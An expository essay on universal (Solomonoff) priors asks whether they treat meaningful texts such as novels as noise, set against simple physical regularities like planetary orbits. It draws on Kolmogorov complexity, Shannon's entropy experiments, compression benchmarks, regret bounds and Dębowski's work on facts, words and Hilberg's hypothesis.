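# How universal priors over programs treat meaningful texts and simple physical regularities

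## What a universal prior is and what it measures

A universal prior assigns a probability to every possible string of data before any data has been seen. It treats each string as the possible output of a computer program and gives more probability to strings that shorter programs can produce. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff, and many writers call it the Solomonoff prior. Solomonoff induction is prediction that starts from such a prior and updates it on the data seen so far. The prior belongs to algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that generate it. Among the prior's defenders, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) suggest in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that it settles the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference.

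Such a prior works best on laws of physics, since a short rule, applied repeatedly, can account for an endless run of observations. A novel is a harder case because nobody knows a short rule that produces it, even though any reader can see that it is full of order.

### The problem of choosing a prior

Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner who receives new data multiplies each hypothesis's prior, the probability it had beforehand, by the probability the hypothesis gives to the data, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The probability a hypothesis gives to the data is often easy to work out, but the prior has to come from somewhere else. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the usual view among Bayesian philosophers, that a rational reasoner needs coherent beliefs and proper updating but no particular starting point. Similarly, in machine learning, every learning method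 carries assumptions that help it in some circumstances and hurt it in others.

A prior with no preferences among strings gives each string of n bits the same probability, 2^−n. Nobody can learn from data with such a prior, because the next bit is always a fair coin toss, whatever came before. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) illustrates the problem with a string of one hundred 1s. Fair coin flips produce this string with probability 2^−100, about 10^−30, the same as any other string of that length, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a simple mechanism. Laplace made the same observation around 1800 but had no way to quantify it.

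In a report of November 1960, Solomonoff proposed a universal prior that gives a sequence the probability 2^−n if its shortest description has n binary digits, where a description is a program for a general-purpose computer. Gács and Vitányi (2011) reproduce the passage in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. The first example Solomonoff gives there of a long sequence of symbols is "a passage of English text". He wrote that the text counts as simple, and has high prior probability, if a very brief description of it exists, but he did not say in that passage whether one does.

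*A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, the journal version (Solomonoff, 1964), set out four models of prediction, though Solomonoff acknowledged that it contained few rigorous results. One difficulty was that the programs' weights added up to infinity. There are 2^n binary programs of length n, so if each has weight 2^−n, the programs of each length add one to the total. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, solved this problem around 1970 with a cleaner kind of machine, and his definition is the one used today.

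### Random input to a computer

Levin's machine reads its input one bit at a time and writes its output one symbol at a time. It can never erase what it has written. Now let the input be an endless series of fair coin flips, and ask how probable it is that the output begins with some particular string x. That probability is the prior:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

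Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and 2^(−|p|) is the chance that the coin flips produce p. "Minimal" means that the machine would not have written all of x if it had stopped reading one bit earlier. This condition avoids counting the same stretch of input twice.

A toy machine shows the sum at work. Suppose the machine obeys five instructions:

- 0 means "copy to the output whatever bits follow".
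- 10 means "print 1s for ever".
- 110 means "print 0101… for ever".
- 1110 means "print each following bit twice".
- 1111 sends the machine into a loop in which it prints nothing.

For strings of four bits the sums come out like this.

| String x | Programs whose output begins with x | M(x) | −log₂ M(x), in bits | Shortest program, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 10, 01111, 111011 | 19/64 | 1.75 | 2 |
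| 0101 | 110, 00101 | 10/64 | 2.68 | 3 |
| 1100 | 01100, 111010 | 3/64 | 4.42 | 5 |
| 1101 | 01101 | 2/64 | 5 | 5 |

The string 1101 fits none of the patterns, so the machine can produce it only by copying. A run of four 1s is already more than nine times as probable as 1101. A run of twenty 1s is about 524,000 times as probable as a patternless string of the same length, because the copying program grows by one bit for every symbol while the program for the run stays at two bits.

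M is enough to make predictions, because the probability that x continues with y is M(xy) divided by M(x). After 1111, the toy machine's prior gives a fifth 1 the probability 35/38, about 92 per cent. The remaining 8 per cent comes from the copying and doubling programs, which might output a 0 next.

The values of M for all sixteen four-bit strings add up to 60/64. The missing 1/16 went to the instruction that prints nothing. Real universal priors also sum to less than one, because some programs stop producing output and no procedure can identify them all in advance. Mathematicians therefore call M a semimeasure rather than a probability measure. Gács and Vitányi report that this bothered Solomonoff, who kept rescaling his priors to sum to one long after Levin's formalism was generally accepted.

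The toy machine can do only five things, whereas a universal machine can imitate every other machine. For any machine T, there is a fixed piece of code that, when placed before a program for T, makes the universal machine behave as T would. A universal prior is the sum above, taken over the programs of a universal machine. The universal machine, or programming language, used to measure program length is called the reference machine. Solomonoff applied Laplace's assumption of equal probability to programs of the same length instead of to outputs, which makes some outputs far more probable than others.

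### Code length, complexity and incompressibility

The last two columns of the table measure closely related quantities. The code length of a string under a probability assignment is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, which is the number of bits an ideal code based on those probabilities would need to specify it. A string with probability 1/2 therefore has a code length of one bit, and a string with probability 1/1,024 has a code length of ten. Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on the reference machine. Solomonoff arrived at it as a by-product of his work on prediction, and Kolmogorov reached it independently a few years later while studying randomness.

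The two numbers can differ because the prior adds up the weights of all the programs for a string, while K is the length of the shortest one. Together, 1,024 programs of 30 bits carry as much weight as a single program of 20 bits. In the table, 1111 has a code length of 1.75 bits and a shortest program of 2 bits. For universal machines of Levin's kind, Gács and Vitányi show that the code length under M is never more than the length of the shortest program, and is less by at most twice the logarithm of that length. If the shortest program is a million bits long, the gap is at most about 40 bits. Hutter and colleagues describe a related prior, for programs that print a string and then halt, in which the gap never exceeds a fixed constant. Under either prior, saying that a book-length string is improbable means nearly the same as saying that it has no short program.

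A string is incompressible if it has no program appreciably shorter than itself. This is the formal sense in which a single string can be random, or noise. Almost all strings are random in this sense, because there are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−20) programs shorter than n − 20 bits, and each program prints at most one string and halts. So fewer than one string in a million has a program more than twenty bits shorter than itself, and coin flips almost always produce an incompressible string. The definition depends only on programs and their lengths, not on whether anybody finds the string interesting.

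### The prior as a mixture of models

Short programs can account for random events as well as deterministic patterns. In the toy machine, the instruction 0 is one bit long, so it comes up with probability 1/2, and each output bit after it is a fair coin flip. We can therefore describe the same machine as a lottery over models. With probability 1/2 the data come from a fair coin, with probability 1/4 they are all 1s, with probability 1/8 they alternate, and so on down the list.

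The same holds on a universal machine. A program begins with a description of another machine, which then reads the remaining bits as its random input. M(x) is a weighted sum of the probabilities that different probabilistic models assign to x, and a model with a k-bit description gets a weight of at least 2^−k. These models include ones that leak probability in the way described above. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, an online exposition of the proof, describes this as first drawing the "probabilistic physical laws" of a universe and then drawing its history. Mathematicians had long known that the random-program form and the mixture form agree up to a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the two classes of priors are exactly the same.

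A model can thus allow for random events. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a binary sequence that alternates between digits of π and random bits. A predictor that uses the universal prior eventually gives the digits of π probabilities close to 1 and the random bits probabilities close to 1/2. Each random bit adds about one bit to the code length, but the digits of π remain predictable. The prior gives every string at least the probability a model assigns it multiplied by that model's weight. Not knowing the right model in advance therefore adds at most the length of that model's description to the total code length, however long the string is.

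Sterkenburg uses these equivalences to question whether the prior has much to do with simplicity. Feeding universal machines the flips of a biased coin, or input from many other random sources, yields the same class of priors, even though a program's weight then no longer depends on its length alone. He argues that the predictions are reliable because every computable model has some positive weight, and that they would be reliable even if short models did not have more. This is a serious objection to treating the prior as a proof of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation. It is a weaker objection to using the prior as a measure, because once the reference machine and fair-coin input are fixed, each string has a definite probability, and one can compare a novel's probability with those of other strings.

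### Why nobody can compute it

There is no general method for calculating M(x) exactly. It would require knowing which programs eventually print x, and no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program that has been running for a long time will ever print anything more. The best available procedure runs all programs side by side and adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a new minimal program p prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but one can never tell how far below M(x) it still is.

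Kolmogorov complexity, K, is also uncomputable. If some program could compute K for any string, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. This second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the claim that no program that short can print the string.

Predictions are even harder to compute, because each is a ratio of two such rising totals and can go up or down as the calculation continues. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies how far from computable the prior and its predictions are. A cleverer design could not make a universal predictor computable, as shown by an argument of the philosopher Hilary Putnam that Sterkenburg retells. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to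 which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, because we can generate it by running the predictor, but the predictor never learns to predict it.

When a file compressor shrinks a text, it sets an upper limit on K, because the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that produces the text. Failing to shrink the text further doesn't set a lower limit, since a shorter program might exist that no one has thought of. In fact, beyond a certain level of complexity, no fixed system of axioms can prove that a particular string is that complex. A long string can be overwhelmingly likely to be noise, as with coin flips, but no such system can prove that it is.

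### Changing the reference machine

All of these lengths depend on the reference machine, and a programmer can give any chosen string a short program by building the string into the language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. If U and V are two universal machines, there is a constant c such that, for every string x, the complexities K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c bits. This is because an interpreter for V's language can be written in U's language. Putting the interpreter in front of any program for V gives a program for U that is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. Code lengths under the two priors likewise differ by a bounded number of bits, and the probabilities by a bounded factor. These bounds need not be small. Sterkenburg points out that for any one string, a suitable second machine can make the difference as large as one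 likes.

### A planet, a book and a series of coin flips

A physical regularity is a pattern that a short law generates. Semantically rich data are artefacts, especially texts, whose regularities come largely from the world their authors describe and from the conventions of language and genre those authors share. The two differ in where their order comes from, and a single file, such as an astronomer's notebook, can contain both.

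Three strings will represent the possibilities. Each is four million bits long, about the length of a text with half a million characters at eight bits per character.

The first is an ideal planetary record, which lists the positions of a single planet that follows a perfect ellipse round its star. The positions are taken at equal intervals and rounded to a fixed number of digits, with no measurement error. A program that prints this record contains the law of motion, a few constants for the orbit, each with a modest number of digits, and a loop that computes each position in turn. A record twice as long would need almost no extra code, because the same loop would run for more steps.

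The second string is a book, such as an English novel in a standard character code. The third records four million fair coin flips, and its shortest program is almost certainly little more than a print instruction followed by the flips themselves.

An ordinary compression program can shorten the book because some letters are more common than others, words recur, and sentences follow a grammar. But spelling and grammar leave much of the content undetermined, such as the fact that the heroine has a brother or that the letter arrives a day late. The author chose these details, and a program that prints the novel has to reproduce them. They may follow from some deeper rule, as the planet's positions do, or the program may have to store them explicitly, as it would a series of coin flips.

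## How much probability a book gets compared with an orbit and with coin flips

There is a short argument that a universal prior treats books as noise:

- The prior gives a string substantial probability only if the string has a short program.
- Nobody knows a very short program for any particular book, and there is no reason to expect one.
- A string without a short program is random in the theory's sense.
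- So a particular book is random in the theory's sense.

It is plausible that no very short program prints a given book. An entry on algorithmic complexity at the forum LessWrong uses the example of *Romeo and Juliet*. There are only about a trillion 40-bit programs, so it would be an astonishing coincidence if one of them printed the exact text of the play.

The argument uses "short" in two senses. A book has no short program in the sense that every program for it has a great many bits, whereas a random string has no program appreciably shorter than the string itself. If a text of four million bits has a program of one million bits, the text is extremely improbable under the prior but also very far from random. *Romeo and Juliet*, for example, compresses a lot even with simple algorithms, according to LessWrong. The argument therefore shows that a book needs many bits, but not that it needs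 as many as its own length, and we have to measure to find out how many it does need.

### Guessing the next letter

A fairer baseline for a text of a million characters is random typing on 27 keys, the 26 letters and the space. Each character then carries log₂ 27 bits, about 4.75, so the whole string needs about 4.75 million bits. The eight bits per character of a standard character code are a poor baseline because prose never uses most of the 256 possible combinations, so even random typing would look compressible in that code.

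English needs far fewer bits. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated its entropy, the average number of bits per letter that an ideal code would use. Using letter frequencies alone brings the figure down to 4.03 bits, using the frequencies of letter pairs to 3.32, and using word frequencies to 2.14. Frequency tables miss grammar, idiom and meaning, so Shannon turned to human readers, who already know a great deal about English.

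In the experiment, a person guessed an unfamiliar text one letter at a time, guessing at each letter until they got it right. One of the texts began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". The R of "reverse" took fifteen guesses and the V took seventeen, but the next three letters each took one. In general, errors clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

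Shannon then replaced each letter with the number of guesses it had taken. The text can be recovered from these numbers, because an exact copy of the guesser could make the same guesses in the same order and stop at the right one. The numbers also take few bits to encode, since most of them are 1s. The main experiment used a hundred samples of fifteen letters from one book, Dumas Malone's *Jefferson the Virginian*, and the subject could consult frequency tables and a dictionary. In a further test with about a hundred preceding letters known, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, so a 1 took only about a third of a bit to encode. The entropy of the guess numbers gives an upper bound on the entropy of English, and this bound came to 1.3 bits per letter. For a lower bound, Shannon calculated the least entropy a language could have if an ideal guesser produced those frequencies, and got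 0.6 bits per letter. At these rates a million characters of English would take between 0.6 and 1.3 million bits.

The range is only rough. Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error and found that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally harder to guess than ordinary literary prose. In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii repeated the experiment with many people online and criticized Shannon for relying on a single subject. Regularities that extend over chapters might lower the figure, but a hundred letters of context cannot reveal them.

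In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) had subjects bet on the next letter instead of guessing it. A gambler divides her capital among the 27 symbols, and the bet on the correct one pays 27 for 1. If she divides it according to her probabilities, her capital after n letters is 27^n times the probability she gave to the whole text. Her final capital therefore determines the text's code length under her beliefs. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, report that this method gave an upper estimate of 1.25 bits per character. At that rate, the gambler's capital grows about elevenfold with every letter. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, used simulated guessers to argue for 1.1 bits or less.

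### Compression records

Shannon's guesser was a person, so a program that relied on such a guesser would have to contain a copy of one. Compression software allows a stricter test, because we can count the bits of the predictor along with those of the encoded text. Better prediction shortens the encoding. Tommy He (2026) points out in *tufazip* that doubling the probability assigned to the symbol that comes next saves one bit.

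A common test file is enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the combined size of the compressed file and the decompression software. The old utility gzip compresses enwik9 to a total of 322.6 million bytes, or 2.58 bits per byte of text. In March 2026 the leading program's total was 107.3 million, or 0.86 bits per byte. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, a Tom's Hardware article that appeared after the benchmark's November update, lists a newer program, cmix-neif 2.0, at 89.35 million bytes, or 0.71 bits per byte.

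The Hutter Prize rewards progress on the same file under tighter rules that limit memory and running time and forbid programs from reading outside files or dictionaries. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the current record of 110.8 million bytes in September 2024, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. Someone may beat it soon, since Bowery (2026), in *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, reports a thirtyfold rise in the rate of entries.

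These rates do not apply directly to a novel, because the Wikipedia file contains a lot of markup and its billion bytes give a program far more to learn from than one book does. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether the record-holding programs learn syntax, semantics or just formatting, and warns that someone could tailor a compressor to this one file.

Every such figure is an upper bound on K. Between 2006 and 2017, the best result in the Hutter Prize tables for the first hundred million bytes of the file fell from 1.466 to 1.225 bits per character because people found better programs, while the file's complexity stayed the same. An upper bound can also be very loose. The online textbook chapter *Kolmogorov Complexity*, from Bayes, Bits & Brains, points out that the digits of π have many random-like properties, yet a very short program prints a million of them. Nobody can rule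 out that the book also has a far shorter program than any found so far.

### The cost of a model of English

A program that outputs a book has to specify a model of which texts are likely and a residual, the bits that pick out this book given the model. A better model shortens the residual but may take more bits to describe. For a single book, those extra bits can easily outnumber the bits removed from the residual.

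A standard test version of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, about 152,000 bytes long, shows the trade-off. The compressed sizes below come from Wizwand's *Lossless Compression on alice29.txt (test)*, and the decompressor sizes for gzip and cmix come from Mahoney. Tacconelli (2026) built the third program, Nacrith, around a pretrained language model whose weights (the numbers set in training) take up about 500 million bytes.

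| Program | Compressed book, in bytes | Decompressor or model, in bytes | Total, in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 54,191 | 38,801 | 92,992 |
| cmix | 31,076 | 281,387 | 312,463 |
| Nacrith | 17,458 | about 500,000,000 | about 500,000,000 |

The total gets longer as compression improves. Only gzip, which compresses the least of the three, yields a program shorter than the book itself. Nacrith saves 13,618 bytes compared with cmix, so it would have to compress about 37,000 books of this length to make up for the size of its model. The model might have memorised much of *Alice* because the book is so famous, but Tacconelli reports even better compression, 0.723 bits per byte, on a document published after the model's training data ended.

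The size of the model still matters when the text is a billion bytes long. Tommy He entered a neural network that learns as it compresses, and the first version began with no trained weights. Tom's Hardware gives its total as 105.98 million bytes. Adding a small pretrained starter model of 4.33 million bytes reduced the total to 105.39 million, because better predictions saved slightly more bytes than the starter added. A larger starter improved the predictions enough to shrink the compressed text to 99.17 million bytes, but the extra weights made the total larger than the first version's. Tsai (2026) compressed the same file to about 18 per cent of its original size counting the language model, and to 8.5 per cent at best without counting it.

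A universal prior automatically counts the size of the model, because it weights each program by its whole length. A huge model that predicts *Alice* well therefore adds little to the book's probability if *Alice* is the only thing to predict.

On a million-character book, even a crude compressor saves far more bits than its decompressor adds. If gzip did as well on the book as on *Alice*, the text would take 2.85 million bits and the decompressor another 310,000. The total of about 3.2 million is a third less than the 4.75 million that random typing requires. This assumes a reference machine that resembles an ordinary computer. If both compressors kept their *Alice* rates, the more elaborate cmix would give a smaller total than gzip for books longer than about 1.6 million characters.

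An upper bound is enough to show that the book is not noise. Fewer than one string in 2^c can be shortened by more than c bits, by the same counting argument that shows most strings are incompressible. Gzip shortens the book by more than 1.5 million bits, so fewer than one in 2^1,500,000 of the strings the typist could have produced is as compressible as the book.

### Orbits with and without measurement error

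Suppose the ideal planetary record is also a million characters long. Its whole program should need only a few thousand bits, including the instruction to stop after a million characters, which is short because one million is a simple number. The book therefore needs hundreds of times as many bits as the planetary record.

Astronomers' instruments introduce errors into their records. If each recorded position has six digits and the last three are pure instrument noise, even an exact law of motion can predict only the first three. A random decimal digit takes log₂ 10 bits, about 3.32, so the half a million noisy digits in a million digits of readings take about 1.66 million bits. That is half of what a million random digits would need. At Shannon's upper bound of 1.3 bits per letter, English prose needs only 27 per cent of the bits that random typing would. The measured record therefore compresses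 less than the book, even though we know the exact law behind the record and have no comparable law for the book.

Much of the appeal of "texts are noise" comes from comparing a real book with an idealised orbit. Measured data from a simple physical system can have a residual as large as a novel's, or larger, depending on how precisely the observer records the readings and how much of that precision is spurious.

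### One string and a whole kind of string

The comparisons so far have been between particular strings. The order changes if we instead compare the probability that a sample from the prior will be noise of some sort with the probability that it will be an orbit of some sort.

The table below splits each program into a part that describes the kind of string and a part that picks out one example. The numbers for the first part are round guesses. The guess for English is optimistic because it assumes that a model of about 37,500 bytes can reach Shannon's 1.3 bits per letter. The compressor cmix reached only 1.64 bits per byte on *Alice*, with a decompressor more than seven times that size.

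| A million characters of | Bits for the kind | Bits for one example | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal orbit | 5,000 | 300 | 5,300 |
| English prose | 300,000 | 1,300,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Measured orbit, half its digits noise | 5,000 | 1,661,300 | 1,666,300 |
| Random typing | 100 | 4,755,000 | 4,755,100 |

A particular string whose total is t bits has a probability of roughly 2^−t. On these figures, the ideal orbit is about 10^480,000 times as probable as the book. The book is about 10^950,000 times as probable as any particular randomly typed string, so it is closer in bits to the orbit than to the random string.

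The total probability of each kind of string depends only on the first column of numbers. A 100-bit program that copies its random input to the output has a 2^−100 chance of coming up, and almost all of its outputs are incompressible. Orbits as a kind get about 2^−5,000, and English prose gets about 2^−300,000. Noise is therefore by far the most probable of these kinds, but an individual noise string is less probable than an individual orbit or prose text because the copying program's probability is divided among 2^4,755,000 different outputs.

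The prior thus makes noise likely as a kind of string, even though each noisy string is unlikely. The "texts are noise" argument is about an individual string, the book, so it can't rest on the probability of a whole kind. Nor does the low probability of each noisy string imply that a world without noise is likely under a universal prior.

### What a sample from the prior looks like

To sample from the prior, we feed coin flips to the reference machine and read its output. A universal machine can produce every computable pattern, but like the toy machine, it is most likely to receive a short program. The output might be a simple repetition, pure noise, a simple pattern with random bits mixed in, or nothing at all, in proportions that depend on the machine. We could keep sampling practically forever without seeing an English novel.

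Leuenberger (2025), in *Infinite entropy of universal prior and its implications for our universe*, asks how a universal prior could explain why the laws of physics are simple. Entropy is the average code length of a sample, and a textbook exercise shows that it is infinite for a universal prior. If our universe were a sample from the prior, its expected complexity would be infinite too. Leuenberger also asks whether the infinite entropy might account for the richness of nature.

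The result concerns the version of the prior in which a program prints a string of any length and then halts. (For strings of a fixed length n, the entropy can't exceed n bits.) One small program is enough to make the entropy infinite. It uses its random input to toss a coin until the first tails, and if that takes k tosses, it copies the next 2^k random bits to the output and halts. The probability of needing exactly k tosses is 2^−k, so each possible value of k adds 2^−k × 2^k = 1 bit to the average output length. Since k can be any positive integer, that average is infinite. Nearly all of these outputs are incompressible, so their average code length is infinite too. The universal prior gives this program positive weight, so the average code length under the whole prior is also infinite.

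Yet half of the program's outputs are two bits long, and only about one in 524,000 is longer than a million bits. The average is infinite because of very rare, very long outputs. Aram Ebtekar, replying to Leuenberger, argued that expected values matter only when there are many independent samples, and proposed considering the probability that a sample has high complexity instead. That probability can be small even when the average is infinite. A complex sample also doesn't require complicated laws. The coin-tossing program has a very short rule, and its longest outputs are complex only because of the random bits it copies.

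## What the prior learns as it reads more text

The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities that the prior gives to each symbol after seeing the ones before it. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding code lengths, so the code length of a book is the sum of the code lengths of its characters. A character to which the prior gave probability 0.99 adds only about a seventieth of a bit. This sum shows how many bits each part of a text takes, and how the code length of a page changes with the number of pages before it.

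### The cost of not knowing the model

Suppose that some computable model μ predicts a text well and that a description of μ takes k bits. Since μ has a weight of at least 2^−k in the prior's mixture, every string x satisfies

M(x) ≥ 2^−k × μ(x).

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + k.

A predictor's regret against another is its extra code length on the same data, so the prior's regret against μ is at most k bits.

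Sterkenburg stresses that a bound of this kind holds for each individual sequence, with no assumption about where the sequence came from. It therefore applies to a novel even if the novelist is not a computer program. Only the rival prediction method has to be a program, as every compressor and language model is.

If μ is a deterministic law, it assigns probability 1 to the actual record, so the prior's code length for the record is at most k bits. Each time the prior gives the correct symbol a probability of one half or less, that symbol adds at least one bit to the code length, so this can happen at most k times, even in an endless record. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) proves a related bound on the total probability that the prior gives to wrong symbols. This total is at most k ln 2, or about 0.69k, because 1 − p is never larger than −ln p, where p is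 the probability given to the correct symbol.

When μ is probabilistic, even someone who knows it will often guess wrong, so the useful comparison is between the two sets of probabilities. Solomonoff's bound says that if a sequence of bits really comes from μ, then

the expected sum of (M's probability of a 1 − μ's probability of a 1)² over all steps ≤ (k ln 2)/2, or about 0.35k.

The squared gap at any step is at most half the expected regret at that step, measured in natural logarithms. These regrets add up to at most k ln 2, even over an infinite sequence, so the gap has to shrink towards zero.

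Decisions based on the prior also come close to the best possible. Suppose a model has a 5,000-bit description and each bad decision loses at most one point. If someone who knew the model perfectly would still expect to lose a million points, then by Hutter's bound, someone relying on the prior would expect to lose at most about 1.17 million. If the expected loss with perfect knowledge were 100 million points, the bound would be about 101.7 million.

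For the ideal planetary record, the law and its constants took about 5,300 bits. A digit adds 3.32 bits to the total error when the prior gives all ten possible digits equal probability, so this can happen for at most about 1,600 digits. The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs, so some of the mistakes could come late.

A model of English takes many more bits to specify. If it takes 300,000, as guessed earlier, the regret could be 0.3 bits per character on a book of a million characters, about a quarter of what Shannon's best guesser needed. Over a thousand such books, 300,000 bits is only 0.0003 bits per character.

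The prior can give most of its weight to a modest model at first and shift to a richer one later, much as cmix compresses better than gzip only on longer books. Suppose a model that covers how people and places usually behave takes 2.7 million bits more to describe than a model of spelling and common phrases, but saves 0.7 bits per character. Those savings make up for the longer description after about four books. By the tenth book the richer model is ahead by more than 4 million bits, and the modest one has almost no influence on the predictions.

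### Pattern and chance in the same data

In the measured orbit, each reading has six digits, and the law predicts only the first three. A program that stores the record uses about 20 bits per reading. So does a program that treats every digit as random, because storing patternless digits takes as many bits as drawing them by chance. A program that contains the law uses only 10 bits per reading, all for the three noisy digits.

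If the law and its constants take 5,300 bits, the program that contains them makes up for its greater length after about 530 readings. Every later reading multiplies the odds in its favour by a thousand, because the program gives the actual reading a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a million. The noisy digits stay unpredictable, but the prior still learns the law.

Contributors to online forums have disagreed about whether this is good enough. One objector gave the example of a digital camera whose pictures contain random noise. Solomonoff induction keeps only the programs that reproduce every past picture exactly, including the noise, whereas people accept a simple explanation that fits roughly. The objector compared the method to PNG, an image format that preserves every pixel and compresses photographs badly, and human judgement to JPEG, which discards fine detail and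 keeps what matters. The objector's concern was that a method that must reproduce irreducible randomness will overfit and lose the patterns people care about.

The reply was that a program that compresses the meaningful part and copies the noise is shorter than one that copies both. Larger errors also take more bits to correct, so the prior can favour a theory for being nearly right even though it demands an exact fit. The objector had denied this on the grounds that every scientific theory is strictly false. Suppose one theory takes 100 bits more to describe than another and its errors are 5 per cent smaller. The more accurate theory saves log₂ 1.05, or about 0.07 bits, on each observation, so the two become equally probable after about 1,400 observations. After fewer than a hundred more, the more accurate theory is a hundred times as probable as the other.

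The reply is right about any pattern that keeps recurring, but the pattern has to save more bits than it takes to describe. If a novelist's irony takes 1,000 bits to describe and saves 50 bits per book, the savings match the description only after twenty books, though a good reader might notice the irony within a chapter. The prior also weights all bits equally, so the name of the murderer counts for no more than a misprint that takes the same number of bits to encode.

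### A fact that nobody could have guessed

Much of a text consists of arbitrary facts. Suppose a novel gives a prisoner the number 482915, and nothing earlier in the book hints at it. There are a million six-digit numbers, so encoding the first mention takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20, bits. Just before that mention, the prior's mixture contains a million equally weighted variants of the same model that differ only in the prisoner's number, and the mention eliminates all but one.

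After its first mention, the number is easy to predict. If each later mention gets probability 0.99, the next forty-nine add only 0.7 bits to the 20 bits for the first, so all fifty take less than 21 bits. A predictor with no memory would need 20 bits each time, about 1,000 in total.

This calculation assumes that the prior has already learned that prisoners keep their numbers. That rule is part of the general model, and the bits that encode it are shared with every other name, address and date that stays the same through a book. The calculation also leaves out the bits needed at every mention to predict when the author will bring up the number again.

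### Texts as repeated descriptions of facts

Łukasz Dębowski's *There Are Fewer Facts Than Words* (2022) builds a model of text on this distinction between the facts and the choice of which fact to mention. The model is an endless text made up of statements of the form "fact number k has the value z". Each value is a single bit that never changes, and the whole list of values is incompressible. Each statement gives the value of a randomly chosen fact, and the probability of choosing fact k is proportional to k^−α, where α is greater than 1. This imitates Zipf's law, the observation that a few words are very common and most are rare. Dębowski calls such a source a Santa Fe process.

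In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) calls the list of values "knowledge" and the sequence of choices "narration". A fact makes its statement one bit less predictable only the first time it is mentioned. After n statements, the number of distinct facts mentioned is roughly proportional to n^(1/α). If α is 1.25, the exponent is 0.8, and a text ten times as long covers about 6.3 times as many facts. New facts keep appearing, but they make up a shrinking share of the text.

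No program can generate the list of facts, so a predictor with all of them built in would not be computable, and the regret bound doesn't cover it. The prior's regret against that predictor grows by about one bit each time a fact first appears in the text, without limit. A predictor with only the first 10,000 facts built in is computable, and the prior's regret against it is at most about 10,000 bits plus the length of the rest of that predictor's program.

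Dębowski's theorem about facts and words says that a text must use at least roughly as many distinct words as it describes independent, lasting facts. More exactly, if the number of facts grows as a power of the text's length, the number of words grows as at least the same power. The proof has three steps:

- Facts that a procedure can read off the text, but that no program can generate, must add to the length of the text's shortest program beyond the entropy of the source.
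- In a long text that keeps returning to the same facts, both halves contain them, so the halves share at least that much information.
- For some string length, a table of how often each string of characters follows another accounts for the text as well as its shortest program does. The information that the halves share can't be much larger than this table, whose size depends on the number of distinct strings.

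The theorem counts only facts that a text describes repeatedly, and a recurring expression counts as something like a word of its own. This resolves the apparent paradox that the result holds even though people can combine a small vocabulary into a huge number of statements. The "words" in this version are strings of a fixed length, usually shorter than real words, and Dębowski admits they are an imperfect substitute.

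The theorem also assumes, among other things, a finite alphabet and a complexity that doesn't fall as the text goes on. *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (2017) notes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to Santa Fe processes, because they have infinitely many symbols. The theorem also sets only an upper limit on the number of facts, so real texts might describe far fewer facts than they have words. Dębowski finds this possibility counterintuitive but doesn't rule it out. He also leaves open whether the facts a culture records are really random, since that depends on how much randomness the physical world contains.

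### Hilberg's hypothesis

If texts keep drawing on an unlimited stock of facts, distant parts of a long text should share a lot of information. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg reinterpreted Shannon's guessing data and proposed that the entropy of n characters of English is proportional to √n. A text a hundred times as long would then contain only ten times as much information, and the average information per character would fall towards zero as the text grew. The data covered contexts of at most about 100 characters, and *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) calls the estimate very rough.

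Later researchers mostly use a relaxed version, in which the entropy of n characters is approximately

H(n) = hn + An^β, with β between 0 and 1.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) explains that this version allows a positive entropy rate h, the number of bits per character that remain unpredictable however much context the reader has. The second term covers what a reader gradually learns. Nobody knows the value of h, and *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) describes whether h is above zero as an open question. Researchers can test the hypothesis without knowing h, because it implies that the information shared by two neighbouring blocks of n characters grows as n^β.

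For simple random sources such as a biased coin, shared information grows only logarithmically. Learning the coin's bias from a million flips takes about ten bits, because the number of bits grows as half the logarithm of the number of flips. William Bialek and colleagues argue that no model with a fixed number of adjustable constants can produce power-law growth in shared information. A Santa Fe process can, with β equal to 1/α, despite its very simple structure.

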